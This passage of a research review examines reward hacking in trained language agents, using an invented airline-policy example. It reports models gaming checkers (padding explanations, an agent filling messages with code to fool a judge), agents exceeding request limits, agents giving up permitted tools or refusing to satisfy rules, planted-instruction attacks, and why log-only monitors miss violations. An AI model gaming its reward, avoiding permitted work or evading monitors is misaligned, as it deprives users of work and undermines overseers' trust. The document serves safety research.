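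| Merged features | Precision and recall, with similar features lumped together | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | Precision and recall, as read by Claude Haiku | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Arunkumar and colleagues measured the selection errors and biases given here in an audit on the training policies after these runs. An earlier audit on a single policy, before training, gave similar figures for most checkers.

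### Padding, stalled training and noise

The sufficiency checker tests whether the features an explanation cites would guarantee the decision. Adding an irrelevant feature never weakens that guarantee, so an explanation that cites every feature gets the maximum score. Over training, the number of cited features rose from about 6 to 7.5 in one run and from about 5 to 8.6 in the other, while models trained on the exact score ended just below 4. In the run that ended at a true score of 0.667, the checker scored the same test explanations at 0.940.

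Late in training, one explanation of why an intern's email was blocked cited eight features, of which only three mattered. Its precision was therefore 3/8 and its recall 1, for a true score of 0.55, but the checker gave it 1.00. The padded explanations averaged 57 or 58 words at the end of training, down from 65 or more, so an auditor watching for rambling answers would not have noticed the padding.

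Arunkumar and colleagues had predicted the padding before the run. To test whether it depended on this checker, they added the recall-only one, which also does not penalize irrelevant features. The model padded with that one too, and the checker's score reached 0.974 while the true score fell to 0.692.

Training on the outcome alone failed differently. The prompt states the decision, so nearly every explanation repeated it correctly and earned full marks. In 137 of the 150 steps, all eight explanations in a group earned the same reward, which made every advantage zero. The model mostly stopped learning, and its true score drifted slightly below where it had started. Something similar could happen to a company's agent once it satisfies every encoded clause and completes every task, because the reward would then give it nothing more to learn from.

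Random misreadings gave the model nothing to exploit, but they obscured the useful training signal. Higher misreading rates did more damage. At rates of 15% and 30%, the model ended up worse than before training, even though the checker underestimated the model's performance throughout.

The language-model judge did no measurable harm. It had scored the untrained model's explanations too high, at 0.884 against a true 0.731, and Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the model to exploit this. But the judge usually ranked explanations correctly in the audit, which suggested that the model would not. Group-relative training uses only the differences between scores within a group, so raising all eight explanations' scores by the same amount does not affect training.

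### The runs with a missing rule

The missing-rule checker most resembles a policy checker with an unencoded clause. Its copy of the policy lacked one rule, while the model's prompt contained the whole policy. In the audit on a single policy, deleting the most influential rule changed the decision in 10.1% of all 124,416 cases, and deleting the least influential rule changed it in 2.3%. Yet the models trained on this checker ended at 0.875 and 0.840, within the range of those trained on the exact score.

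This is reassuring about checkers that are slightly out of date, but it is weaker evidence about coverage gaps than it seems. When the missing rule would have decided a case, the checker reaches the opposite decision and marks down a correct explanation. An airline checker without a compensation clause instead gives full marks to a run that deserves less. Also, the eight explanations in a group normally all state the decision given in the prompt, so they lose the same amount and their ranking barely changes. But with the missing compensation clause, the error depends on what the agent does in each run.

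The sufficiency checker is probably the better analogy, even though it has the complete policy. It doesn't check for irrelevant citations, and including them makes it easier to satisfy the requirement it does check.

Another reason for caution is that the true score averages over all test cases, so a model could explain the cases governed by the missing rule much worse without changing the average much. A company would have the same problem if it measured a trained agent's overall compliance instead of its compliance with the omitted clause.

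### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise their first set of runs in a formula:

damage ≈ β × s × u

The formula estimates damage as β × s × u, where damage is how far the true score ends below that of the models trained on the exact score, s is the selection error, and u is the share of training steps in which the rewards within a group differed. β was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so an optimistic checker did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same s and u. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.207, and the observed damage was 0.204.

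They then rewrote the training program and repeated the experiment in eight more configurations, with two models and various settings. The sufficiency checker again lowered the true score, in all ten comparisons and clearly in seven, and each time the model cited more features than its counterpart trained on the exact score. The missing-rule checker again did no harm. Optimistic checkers were again worse than pessimistic ones, but the ratio was too uncertain to estimate precisely.

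Training against the sufficiency checker did less damage in the repetitions, between 0.017 and 0.096, than the 0.218 measured in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations, including the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision of the weights, but none accounted for the difference. The constants in the formula shrank to 0.565 and 0.175. Training on the outcome alone was also less predictable than it had seemed. In one repetition it did 0.094 of damage, as much as the sufficiency checker did, even though the reward again gave the model almost nothing to learn from.

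One repetition of the experiment suggests that a model needs some competence before training against a faulty checker can damage it. Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5-mini showed no clear damage at first, but after more supervised training on good explanations, the same checker lowered its score by 0.087. Extra supervised training did not increase the damage to the other model, Qwen3-4B, so competence may matter only up to a threshold.

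Arunkumar and colleagues also tested the models on real policies that nobody had used in training. The model that had learned to pad kept doing so, and it got the highest combined score of all the models tested. The padding didn't lower its combined score much because these policies are lenient towards indiscriminate citation. However, its recall was 0.965, clearly above the untrained model's 0.800, because it cited nearly every feature. Training directly on real policies was inconclusive because the task was too easy. The untrained model already scored 0.759, and no checker did damage distinguishable from zero.

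### Agents that act

Li and Shi trained agents that take actions. The agents had to read a record before changing it, verify preconditions before acting, and not repeat a request that the system had just refused. None of these rules affects whether the task succeeds. Agents trained on success alone broke the rules in nearly every run, while penalties and credits from a rule engine brought violations close to zero. The compliant agents took about as many actions as before.

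The penalty applies to the action that broke the rule rather than to the whole run. If an agent changes a record without reading it and then does everything else well, training discourages only that change. Under the formula r = u − λv and the basic group-relative method, one violation instead lowers the advantage of every action in the run, including the good ones.

Li and Shi also used TerminalBench, where agents work through a command line on real files. Forbidden actions include deleting whole directories and dropping databases. The two trained Qwen3-4B five times with each reward.

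| Measure | Trained on success alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per run | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per run | About 4 | About 13 |

The difference in tasks solved is within the variation between runs. The experiment shows that the penalised agent was not simply doing less. But both agents failed at nearly everything, so it doesn't show whether a capable agent could avoid destructive commands and still solve as many tasks.

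Li and Shi argue that shortcuts often raise apparent success, since an agent that skips authentication may resolve a case sooner. They don't test this in their experiments, because the rules they chose don't affect success. The TerminalBench figures compare two trained agents, so they cannot show whether training on success made destructive commands more common.

### The inaction trap

Penalties can also teach an agent to do nothing. Suppose an agent is so weak that all four runs in a group fail. In one run it doesn't attempt the task, in two it tries and breaks one rule, and in the last it tries and breaks two. With r = u − λv and λ = 0.5, the rewards are 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1, and the average is −0.5. The run with no attempt has an advantage of +0.5, so training reinforces it. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap.

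In the extreme case, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost reward for each invalid step in a mathematical proof and gained nothing for finishing one. Its success rate fell to about zero in all three training runs, since it could avoid the penalty by attempting no steps. When the reward combined the penalty with credit for progress, two of the three runs still collapsed, while the third reached a perfect success rate. With rewards that contained no penalty, the model kept working in every run.

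Li and Shi derive four design rules for penalties:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can recognise, never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the reward for task success as the main incentive.
3. Give a credit for the compliant action that matches each penalty.
4. Make sure that the agent sometimes takes the compliant action early in training, and that it cannot fake compliance.

The credits matter because a penalty only tells the agent what to avoid. An agent punished for changing records unread could stop changing records, or it could start reading them, and the credit favours reading. On the varied held-out tasks, the penalty alone did not reliably produce agents that were both successful and compliant. Li and Shi also needed a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour. (Yu's self-training on a compiled gate, which had no such credits, taught some avoidance along with compliance.)

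Demonstrations matter most when the agent would never comply by chance. In one task, an agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped this, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its prompt stated the rule. Every method based on rewards alone had a final success rate of zero, because the agent never did what would have earned the reward. After a single demonstration, the agent learned to succeed every time on new instances.

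Li and Shi tested whether a language model could replace the rule engine by having a small model judge its own compliance. In a customer-service task, the judge caught every violation, but about 6% of its reports were false alarms. After training on the judge's verdicts, the model averaged 0.94 violations per run and completed no tasks. With the rule engine, it averaged 0.38 violations and completed 33% of tasks. Li and Shi attribute the failure to the false alarms, because training with a frozen copy of the judge failed in the same way. Their explanation is tentative, since they did only three training runs and success rates varied widely.

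### Why the rules did not improve airline scores

Li and Shi tried three sets of rules with Qwen3-4B on airline tasks in the style of τ-bench. None of the three did better than the reward for task success alone.

When trained with general rules, such as confirming before making a risky call, the agent stopped making those calls within a few rounds and so stopped completing tasks. Procedural rules taken from the airline's policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, didn't cause this collapse, because the agent needs that information to make the right change anyway. With rules about what the policy permits, such as the ban on changing basic economy flights, the agent's best rounds came close to the best rounds without rules. On average, though, its reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35 over 20 rounds, while the reward of an agent trained on success alone rose from 0.09 to 0.50.

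A separate penalty for breaking these rules adds little because the success reward already covers much of what they require. For example, if an agent changes a basic economy flight against the policy, the records end up wrong and the run gets no reward. Most of the remaining difficulty is in working out which permitted change the customer wants, and a rule that specified this would give the agent the answer.

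These scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show that the rules failed to improve compliance. A policy checker adds most by catching violations that the final-state check misses. An airline that encodes only the clauses its final-state check already enforces would accept the drawbacks of penalties for little benefit, while volunteered compensation and early announcements would still go unpenalized.

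### An agent that overloaded its judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes a clear case of an acting agent exploiting its checker. The paper's benchmark has 1,120 tasks on a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, messages and shopping. The checker compares the agent's write calls with a reference list. A program compares exact values, such as which email is being answered, and a language model judges free text. What the agent reads does not affect the result, so this checker would not detect a skipped look-up.

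In some tasks, the user only asks a question, and the agent's single write call is the message containing its answer. The reward then depends almost entirely on the language model judge's assessment of that message. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the checker for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill these messages with increasingly complicated code, and the judge accepted them. In one task, the user wanted to know which contact appeared in the most calendar events. The agent said it had found the answer, then wrote convoluted template commands for counting attendees and never gave a name.

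Froger and colleagues added a check on message style to every task, and the exploit stopped. They don't report how often it occurred or how long it took to develop, so the incident shows that an agent can learn this exploit, but not how likely it is to do so.

On 450 runs labelled by people, 99% of those the finished checker accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a language model that judged everything by itself. But these runs came from agents attempting the benchmark without having been trained against the checker, so they may not include tricks that an agent would discover only after many rounds of such training.

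*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a reward for coding agents in which a language model judges whether the agent has repeatedly tried to fix a program and test it again. An agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times, so the system uses simple programs to penalise repeated and empty commands. These programs can only subtract from the reward, so the agent can't earn anything by gaming them. Gupta and Joshi report that, in rubric training scored by a separate panel, a weak judge can also become less reliable as training proceeds.

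### Which gaps agents exploit

In these experiments, models exploited a gap when they could produce the necessary behaviour and it was rewarded. The model that learned to pad its explanations already cited five or six features before training. Some explanations in each group cited more, and the checker tended to reward those. The Gaia2 agent could write anything in its messages, and one accepted message completed the task.

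Either condition can fail. Li and Shi's agents could easily break the rules about reading records, but doing so earned them no extra reward, so their violations look like neglect. In the task with the protected file, complying would have earned the agent a very high reward, but it never tried to comply.

The reward for exploiting a gap also has to be fairly reliable. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the model did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models began to exploit six of the biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. A short training run with no sign of exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a checker is safe.

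The size of a gap doesn't reliably predict its effect. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted wrong sums if they were close enough to the right answer. When they changed it to accept only errors on one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong sums but training went worse, probably because the checker now pushed the model consistently in one direction. Models can also find odd ways to earn a reward. When a checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese, while an OLMo model added repetitive English words that fooled the language detector.

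For the airline, this suggests ranking missing clauses by what an agent could gain from breaking them. If the airline cannot encode a clause that an agent would gain from breaking, people or a stronger model could check that clause in some of the training runs. Egashira and colleagues tried something comparable by alternating their faulty checker with a correct one. Using the correct checker in one step out of ten was enough when the faulty checker only held the model back, but they needed it in every second step when the faulty checker caused a collapse.

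The larger the penalty, the fewer runs the airline would have to check. In the earlier example, offering compensation raised the success rate from 60% to 80%. If a complete check covers a share f of the runs and subtracts λ for an offer, the average reward is 0.8 − fλ with an offer and 0.6 without one. Offering compensation no longer increases the average reward once fλ reaches 0.2. With λ = 0.5, the airline would have to check 40% of its training runs, but with λ = 2, checking 10% would be enough. The larger penalty also makes the inaction trap more likely, especially if the check sometimes reports violations that did not happen.

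## Whether agents learn the rule, avoid the tool, or comply beyond what is checked

A fall in reported violations can mean several things. Suppose the invented airline trains its agent against the four-clause checker, and violations of the confirmation clause stop. The agent may have learned the clause's condition, so it changes a booking once the customer has confirmed and asks first if they haven't. It may instead have learned avoidance and stopped changing bookings, even for customers who have confirmed. Training on the four clauses may also have made it more careful about the whole policy, so it volunteers compensation less often even though none of the four clauses covers that. This carry-over can occur with either of the other effects.

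Carry-over, in which agents also comply with clauses that are not checked, is the main rival to the idea that they learn they can break those clauses without penalty. In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward can teach a norm only as a penalty to weigh against gains, and that training applies this penalty only to violations that somebody notices. They allow that an agent may count some penalty against a violation even when nobody notices, but hold that a large enough gain will outweigh it.

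### Training on a gate's verdicts

Yu's experiment on AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions, gives detailed evidence about what a model learns from a checker. Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each of three simulated settings (banking, travel and an office workspace) and used a compiled gate to judge the runs. Yu set aside 23 of the 76 user tasks for testing. Qwen3-8B attempted the other 53, with and without planted instructions, for a total of 2,351 runs.

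Yu first fine-tuned the model on 158 runs that had succeeded without a reported violation, which lowered the share of test runs with a violation from 37.2% to 28.8%. Yu then used preference training on 113 pairs of runs. Each pair contained a successful run without a reported violation and a run on the same task that had a violation and was cut off just after the first forbidden call. The share of test runs with a violation fell to 10.3%, averaged over three repetitions. Successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5% by the benchmark's own test, which was not used in this training. The share of completed tasks rose from 35.5% to 39.9%.

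All the runs came from the model before training, so this was not online reinforcement learning, in which the model could have tried new behaviour against the gate and been rewarded for it. The experiment shows what a model can learn from a gate's verdicts, but it gave the model little chance to discover the gate's gaps.

Any preference training might make a model more careful, so Yu repeated the second stage, choosing the rejected runs in other ways.

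| Rejected runs | Share of them with a violation | Test runs with a violation after training |
|---|---|---|
| Failures without a violation | 0% | 31.9% |
| Successful attacks | 54% | 22.0% |
| Any failures | 55% | 20.2% |
| Runs in which the gate found a violation | 100% | 10.3% |

The model evidently learned from the violations, not just from seeing failures. The first control's small size (73 pairs) doesn't explain its result, because training on 73 of the gate-chosen pairs brought the share down to 6.2%. Cutting the rejected runs at the forbidden call may also have helped. The share was 16.9% with cuts at a random turn and 9.2% in the matching repetition, though this difference could be chance.

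### Fewer violations through fewer calls

The clearest case of avoidance came from the τ²-bench airline tasks, where Yu used 16 hand-written rules to label the runs. Before the preference stage, the model passed 40.0% of its 60 test runs. It made 0.78 write calls per run, and 46.8% of them broke a rule. Afterwards it made no write calls in 60 runs, so it had no violations. It still passed 31.7% of the runs, because some tasks require no change to the records. The original model had passed 21.7%, so anyone who compared the two models only on successes and violations would have seen an improvement.

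Yu attributes this to the rejected runs, which contained many write calls that the tasks required. A model trained on such pairs can learn to avoid write calls without learning that the fault was the missing confirmation. This result comes from a single training run, but when Yu chose the rejected runs without regard to violations, the model still made 0.40 write calls per run.

On AgentDojo, the model avoided only some tools. Two of the travel test tasks require a write call, both to create a calendar event. Each task was run with seven different planted instructions, for a total of 14 runs. The model solved 9 of them (64.3%) before training and none afterwards. Over all three settings, its success on tasks that require a write call hardly changed, from 21.5% to 21.1%, because an improvement in the workspace setting nearly offset the loss in travel. Two tasks are far too few to estimate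 how often such losses occur.

In banking, payments that the gate accepted fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. The training data contained no clean example of a payment. The only successful payments went to an account number printed in a bill, and the gate refused them because the number came from neither the user nor the account's history. Some of the fall may be welcome, since the gate also accepts planted payments to payees in the account's history. Avoiding payments can thus reduce the violations that the gate accepts, so a fall in unchecked violations is not by itself evidence of carry-over.

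Models sometimes avoided a tool even when training included examples of its permitted use. The training runs contained 25 permitted calls to the calendar tool, but the model still stopped using it in the travel tests. Yu tried limiting each tool's rejected runs to twice its number of permitted uses, but the trained model still solved neither travel task. It kept using the workspace's tools for creating and extending files, which no rule restricts, about as often as before.

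Yu also tested directly whether the model had learned when it may use a guarded tool or had learned to avoid the tool. In 41 stored situations, the model could use the tool on either a permitted or a forbidden target, and Yu recorded what it did next. Yu trained and tested a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the same way.

| Model | Permitted call | Forbidden call | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 8 | 23 | 10 |
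| Qwen3-8B after training | 10 | 0 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 6 | 8 | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 10 | 0 | 31 |

The larger model usually made no call in place of its 23 forbidden ones. If it had learned only the condition, many of those should have become permitted calls. Its 10 permitted calls were all payments or emails, so it did learn to distinguish targets for those tools. But it withheld every hotel reservation and calendar event, whether permitted or not. Of the 41 situations, 13 also occur in its rejected training runs. The smaller model also stopped making forbidden calls, even though it had no such overlap.

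### Learning when a call is permitted

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) gives better evidence that an agent can learn a condition. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B by group-relative reinforcement learning on simulated work orders. In one type of task, the agent completes computing jobs with help from an outside service, and its instructions state how many requests it may make to that service. Exceeding the limit gets more real work done, which earns more reward. Shen trained one copy of the model only on the reward for work, and deducted 1 point from a second copy's reward in any run that broke a stated limit.

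Shen then tested both copies on 24 tasks, with two attempts at each. Every task had two versions that differed only in the allowance.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on work alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the lower limit | 13 of 48 | 36 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| Work done under the lower limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Runs that lawfully used the extra allowance | 33 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
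| Work done under the higher limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The penalised model used the extra allowance in nearly every run where it had one. In one pair of runs, it made 9 requests under the lower limit and 17 under the higher one. It had learned to stay within the limit without avoiding the service.

This model probably did better than Yu's partly because it was rewarded for work. An agent that gives up a tool it needs loses that reward, whereas preference pairs impose no such penalty. Li and Shi likewise found that penalties without a reward for success led to inaction.

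### Carry-over to rules outside training

Yu tested whether training carries over to a new setting by training Qwen3-8B on only banking and travel, then scoring it on the workspace tasks. The share of runs with a violation fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, close to the 14.1% of a model trained on all three settings. But the workspace rules were not entirely new to the model, because they share two conditions with the travel rules, including the requirement that the user has named the target of an action. Two of the workspace tools also appear in travel.

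| Tool | Also in the travel setting | Runs with a violation before | Runs with a violation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a calendar event | Yes | 22.6% | 8.3% |
| Send an email | Yes | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Delete an email | No | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Delete a file | No | 3.9% | 8.3% |

Most of the gain was on the shared tools, and the counts for the other two are very small. Runs with a forbidden email deletion fell from 4 to 0, and runs with a forbidden file deletion rose from 6 of 155 to 13 of 156. These runs come from only 12 user tasks, repeated with different planted instructions, so one instruction that worked on several tasks could account for the 7 extra file deletions. The figures cannot show that training made the model more likely to delete files, or that the improvement extended to unfamiliar tools. They suggest that the model applied a familiar condition to familiar tools in a new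 setting. Yu likewise claims measurable transfer but no general understanding of policies.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tested transfer to new procedures. They write rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For example,

G(search → F cite)

states that every search must eventually be followed by a citation. Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is

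C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all rules)

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on tasks where it had to follow a procedure, such as processing every item on a list, using tools that do simple arithmetic. They trained it in groups of 16 runs. Half of the reward came from a rule-following score, a quarter from the correctness of the answer and a quarter from similarity to a reference run. A run that breaks rules carrying 2 of the 10 units of weight gets a rule-following score of 0.8.

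| Test | Compliance before → after | Correct answers before → after | Tool calls per run before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two procedures left out of training | 0.628 → 0.803 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 6.3 → 5.8 |
| Unfamiliar tool names | 0.647 → 0.772 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 5.2 → 5.7 |
| Full benchmark | 0.562 → 0.775 | 13.4% → 57.2% | 50.5 → 9.1 |

Avoiding tool calls doesn't explain these gains. With the new procedures and tool names, the model made about as many calls as before. On the full benchmark, it made far fewer calls but gave many more correct answers, so most of the earlier calls had probably achieved little.

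However, the tests give little evidence about unchecked rules, because they use the same kinds of rule as the training, such as rules on the order, number and arguments of calls. Training also rewarded similarity to a reference run, so departing from the procedure usually lowered the reward even where no rule caught it. The model learned to follow new procedures after training in which every part of a procedure affected the reward.

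Elkoussy and Perez also describe a rule that an agent can satisfy by refusing to answer. The rule requires every name, file path and number in the final answer to appear in some tool result, and a refusal need not contain any. They applied it to existing models that answered questions about code, but did not use it in training. With a stricter prompt to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, Gemma-4-31B satisfied the rule in 13.1% of runs, up from 1.6%. Most of the additional runs that satisfied it were refusals, and only 3.4% of all runs were both correct and supported by a tool result. As a training reward, such a rule would encourage refusals unless a reward for correct answers outweighed it.

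Experiments on writing have tested more varied rules. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) used programs to check whether a model obeyed constraints such as a maximum number of sentences. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model was trained on some types of constraint and tested on 58 others. Its score on the new types rose from 25.5 to 44.6, so the training helped considerably with unfamiliar constraints, though the model scored 92.2 on a test of types it had practised.

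Pyatkin and colleagues also found that the trained models tended to prioritize the constraint over the task. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, such a model may satisfy the constraint but give a worse recipe. After this training, the Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

Shen's models faced a larger change. They had trained only on tasks with resource limits and were tested on tasks with rules about evidence and approval. In the new tasks, the agent prepares a piece of work and publishes it. Before it publishes, the owner changes the validation rule and later the terms of approval, so the agent must first get a new test report and a new approval. Shen counted the runs in which the model completed the task without breaking any requirement.

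| New tasks | Before training | Trained on work alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing evidence and approval | 43 of 64 | 34 of 64 | 57 of 64 |
| The same, plus changing permission to use a vendor | 27 of 64 | 29 of 64 | 36 of 64 |

On the tasks with changing evidence and approval, the penalised model complied more often than before training, and the model trained on work alone complied less often. All three versions did the required work in full, so doing less work does not explain the penalised model's higher compliance. Shen also rewrote these tasks for four other settings, such as a warehouse, and the penalised model again did better than the original in each. This is the best evidence of carry-over from online reinforcement learning on agents, although it comes from one trained model of each kind.

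A second test by Shen was less encouraging. The models trained on software repairs, where the penalty applied to invalid test evidence, and then worked on tasks with a spending limit. Before training, the model exceeded the limit in 29 of 48 runs. It exceeded the limit in 36 runs after training on reported repair scores alone, and in 27 after training with the penalty. On a fresh set of tasks, the corresponding counts were 39, 46 and 39 of 62. The penalty prevented training from making the model exceed the limit more often, but it hardly reduced the number of violations below the starting level.

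An experiment with character training gives a weaker hint. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution of five rules, with a language model as the judge. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests that they had rewritten as mathematical problems. The character training slowed the learning of this behaviour, and it did so about as much without the rule against harm. Most of the resistance must therefore have come from the other four rules or from the training as a whole. But how quickly a model learns to break a rule is only an indirect measure of how well it follows that rule.

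### A clause that the agent can read and nobody checks

All these tests of carry-over used new rules that were absent from training. The airline agent, by contrast, has the compensation clause in its prompt throughout training and can break it repeatedly without losing any reward. No one appears to have tested that situation directly yet.

The closest study design again concerns writing. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained models on prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Programs checked length, format and keywords, and a language model judged the rest, such as style. Models trained with either type of check alone did worse than those trained with both.

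When only programs checked the model's responses during training, its score on CFBench, which covers many kinds of constraint, fell from 63.0 to 59.0. When programs and the language model both checked them, the score rose from 63.0 to 72.0. The model trained with only programs may have neglected the constraints they didn't check, but CFBench's overall score cannot confirm this because it also includes constraints they did check. When only the language model judged responses, the score on IFEval, which contains only constraints that a program can check, rose from 68.4 to 76.2. Training on constraints such as style might have improved compliance with these too, but the judge might also have rewarded them directly, since a language model can assess length and format, though less reliably than a program.

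The instructions for Shen's model trained on work alone limited its requests, but its reward did not cover the limit. After training, the model broke the limit in 36 of 48 runs, up from 13 before. On nine separate tasks where the original model had never broken the limit in 36 attempts, the trained model broke it in 32 of 36. This is exploitation, with the penalised copy as the comparison agent. But because the trained model's reward covered no rules at all, it had no practice at compliance that could carry over to the limit.

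It is therefore unknown what happens when an agent is penalised for breaking most clauses but gains from breaking another. Moya and colleagues' condition for the growth of accepted violations suggests when carry-over might outweigh that gain. Carry-over would make their leakage term negative, because the updates that teach the agent to keep the checked clauses would also favour keeping the unchecked one. The opposing term tends to grow with the share of successful runs that already contain the violation. Carry-over is thus more likely to prevent violations of a clause that the agent seldom breaks at first than of one that it often breaks and gains by breaking.

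Shen's results on the new tasks loosely fit this pattern. On the tasks with changing evidence and approval, the model trained on work alone broke a requirement in 30 of 64 runs, but the violation earned more than the best compliant run could in only 6 of them. The penalised model broke a requirement in 7 runs. When the tasks also involved permission to use a vendor, the model trained on work alone broke a requirement in 35 runs, and the violation earned more than compliance could in 20 of them. The penalised model still broke a requirement in 28 runs. Those tasks were also more complicated, so the higher earnings from violations may not explain the difference.

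## What can reveal exploitation of a checker

Moya and colleagues prove that searching a company's training logs is not guaranteed to reveal whether an agent breaks an unchecked clause, even though the logs hold every conversation, verdict and change to the agent. If all the feedback in training comes from the checker, the logs look the same whether the accepted runs follow the policy or break it.

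### What the training record cannot show

Suppose three airlines use the invented six-clause policy with the same four-clause checker. This time, the compensation clause only requires the agent to follow the airline's own practice, which the prompt doesn't describe. Leaving aside the announcement clause, the airlines differ as follows.

| Airline | Unsolicited offers of compensation | Accepted runs that break the policy |
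|---|---|---|
| A | Optional | None |
| B | Forbidden | Those with an offer |
| C | Required | Those without an offer |

All three start with the same agent, the same tasks and the same random choices. The agent produces the same first run, the checker, which ignores compensation, returns the same verdict, and training makes the same adjustment. Every later run is therefore the same too. The three logs are identical, as are any probabilities and gradients calculated from them.

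By Proposition 4.1, a monitor that uses only the log raises an alarm as often at airline A, where nothing is wrong, as at airline B, where violations occur. If it catches the violations at B 90% of the time, it also raises a false alarm at A 90% of the time.

Proposition 4.2 is about identifying which accepted runs break the policy. Suppose the monitor's designer knows that some do, as at airlines B and C, and wants to know whether a particular run is one of them. The monitor gives the same answer at both airlines, and that answer is right at one and wrong at the other, so the probability of error is 1/2 or more for at least one airline.

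Proposition 4.3 is about whether a company can adjust training to make violations rarer without making correct runs rarer. Making offers rarer achieves this at B but does the opposite at C, so no method based on the log alone can guarantee it at both.

The propositions assume that the checker stays fixed during training, that it never rejects a correct run, and that nobody has other information about which runs are correct. Moya and colleagues show that the limits also hold for checkers that reject some correct runs, so the second assumption isn't essential. The third matters most. In the original example, the prompt includes a clause forbidding the agent from volunteering compensation, so anyone who reads the runs with that clause in mind has information that the third assumption rules out. A monitor can succeed, but it needs some knowledge of correctness from outside the checker.

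A limited amount of such knowledge can be enough. In Moya and colleagues' digit-replacement task, 2.2% of the model's answers were correct after ordinary training. Moya and colleagues then repeated the training with audits that showed whether an accepted answer was correct, and made the errors they found less probable. They left out any part of that change that would have slowed the rise in accepted answers. The model reached 97.2% correct answers when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The task was simple and the audits were never wrong, so a company should expect less from audits of customer conversations.

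The practical methods for finding exploitation differ mainly in where they get this outside knowledge.

| Method | Outside knowledge | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the checker before training | A stricter check, or runs known to break the policy | Gaps that no agent has exploited yet | Gaps that the stricter check shares |
| Behavioural signs | An idea of how a good agent would behave | Avoided tools, padded answers | Violations that don't change what the auditor counts |
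| Matched pairs | A fact that decides whether a call is permitted | Agents that ignore a condition or avoid a tool | Clauses for which nobody wrote a pair |
| Reading the agent's reasoning | A reader's understanding of the task | Exploits that the agent writes about | Habits and plausible cover stories |
| Gradient fingerprints | Labels for a few examples | Some exploits behind plausible reasoning | Exploits that don't form a distinct group |
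| A judge model on every run | The full policy | Violations visible in the conversation | Errors that are hard to spot or spread over many turns |

### Testing the checker before training

Fuzzing means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs to find its faults. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to checkers. A script generates wrong answers of known kinds and gives each one to both the checker and a stricter reference version. An answer that the checker accepts and the reference rejects points to a gap in the checker.

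One of Ray's checkers judges tool calls for scheduling events, sending emails and searching. Its first version checked only that the required fields were present, and it accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Checking the tool's name as well reduced this to 374, and checking the values of the arguments reduced it to 187. Three more checks, on unexpected fields, duplicate fields and surrounding text, reduced it to zero. Ray had put the faults in on purpose, so these numbers show how to locate gaps but don't measure how common they are.

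A good test result can also be misleading. Ray tested jsonschema, an open-source validator, on 80 wrong calls, and it accepted none. But it could not parse any of them, so the test did not show whether it could recognise a well-formed call with the wrong content.

The airline could do the same by writing at least one run for each clause that breaks it, then submitting those runs to the checker. A run in which the agent offers an unsolicited voucher would pass, so the airline would discover before training that the checker lacks the compensation clause. This works only if someone has noticed the clause. Arunkumar and colleagues, who audited their checkers by selection error, point out that no audit can find a missing rule without the true policy to compare against.

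Hand-written violations also don't show which gaps the agent is likely to encounter. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether an untrained model's answers could predict this for short Python problems. Each problem came with about three tests, and a later project had added about 105 more. Zhang sampled 16 answers to each problem and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. Zhang then trained the model for 400 steps on the original tests. This audit predicted well where faulty rewards would occur (rank correlation 0.80). On problems it had marked as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded answers failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

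The stricter reference was itself unreliable. Zhang examined all 2,821 of one model's rewarded answers that failed the extra tests, and only 48% were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests. An airline that used a second policy checker as its reference would likewise have to examine the cases where the two checkers disagreed.

### Violations that were there before training

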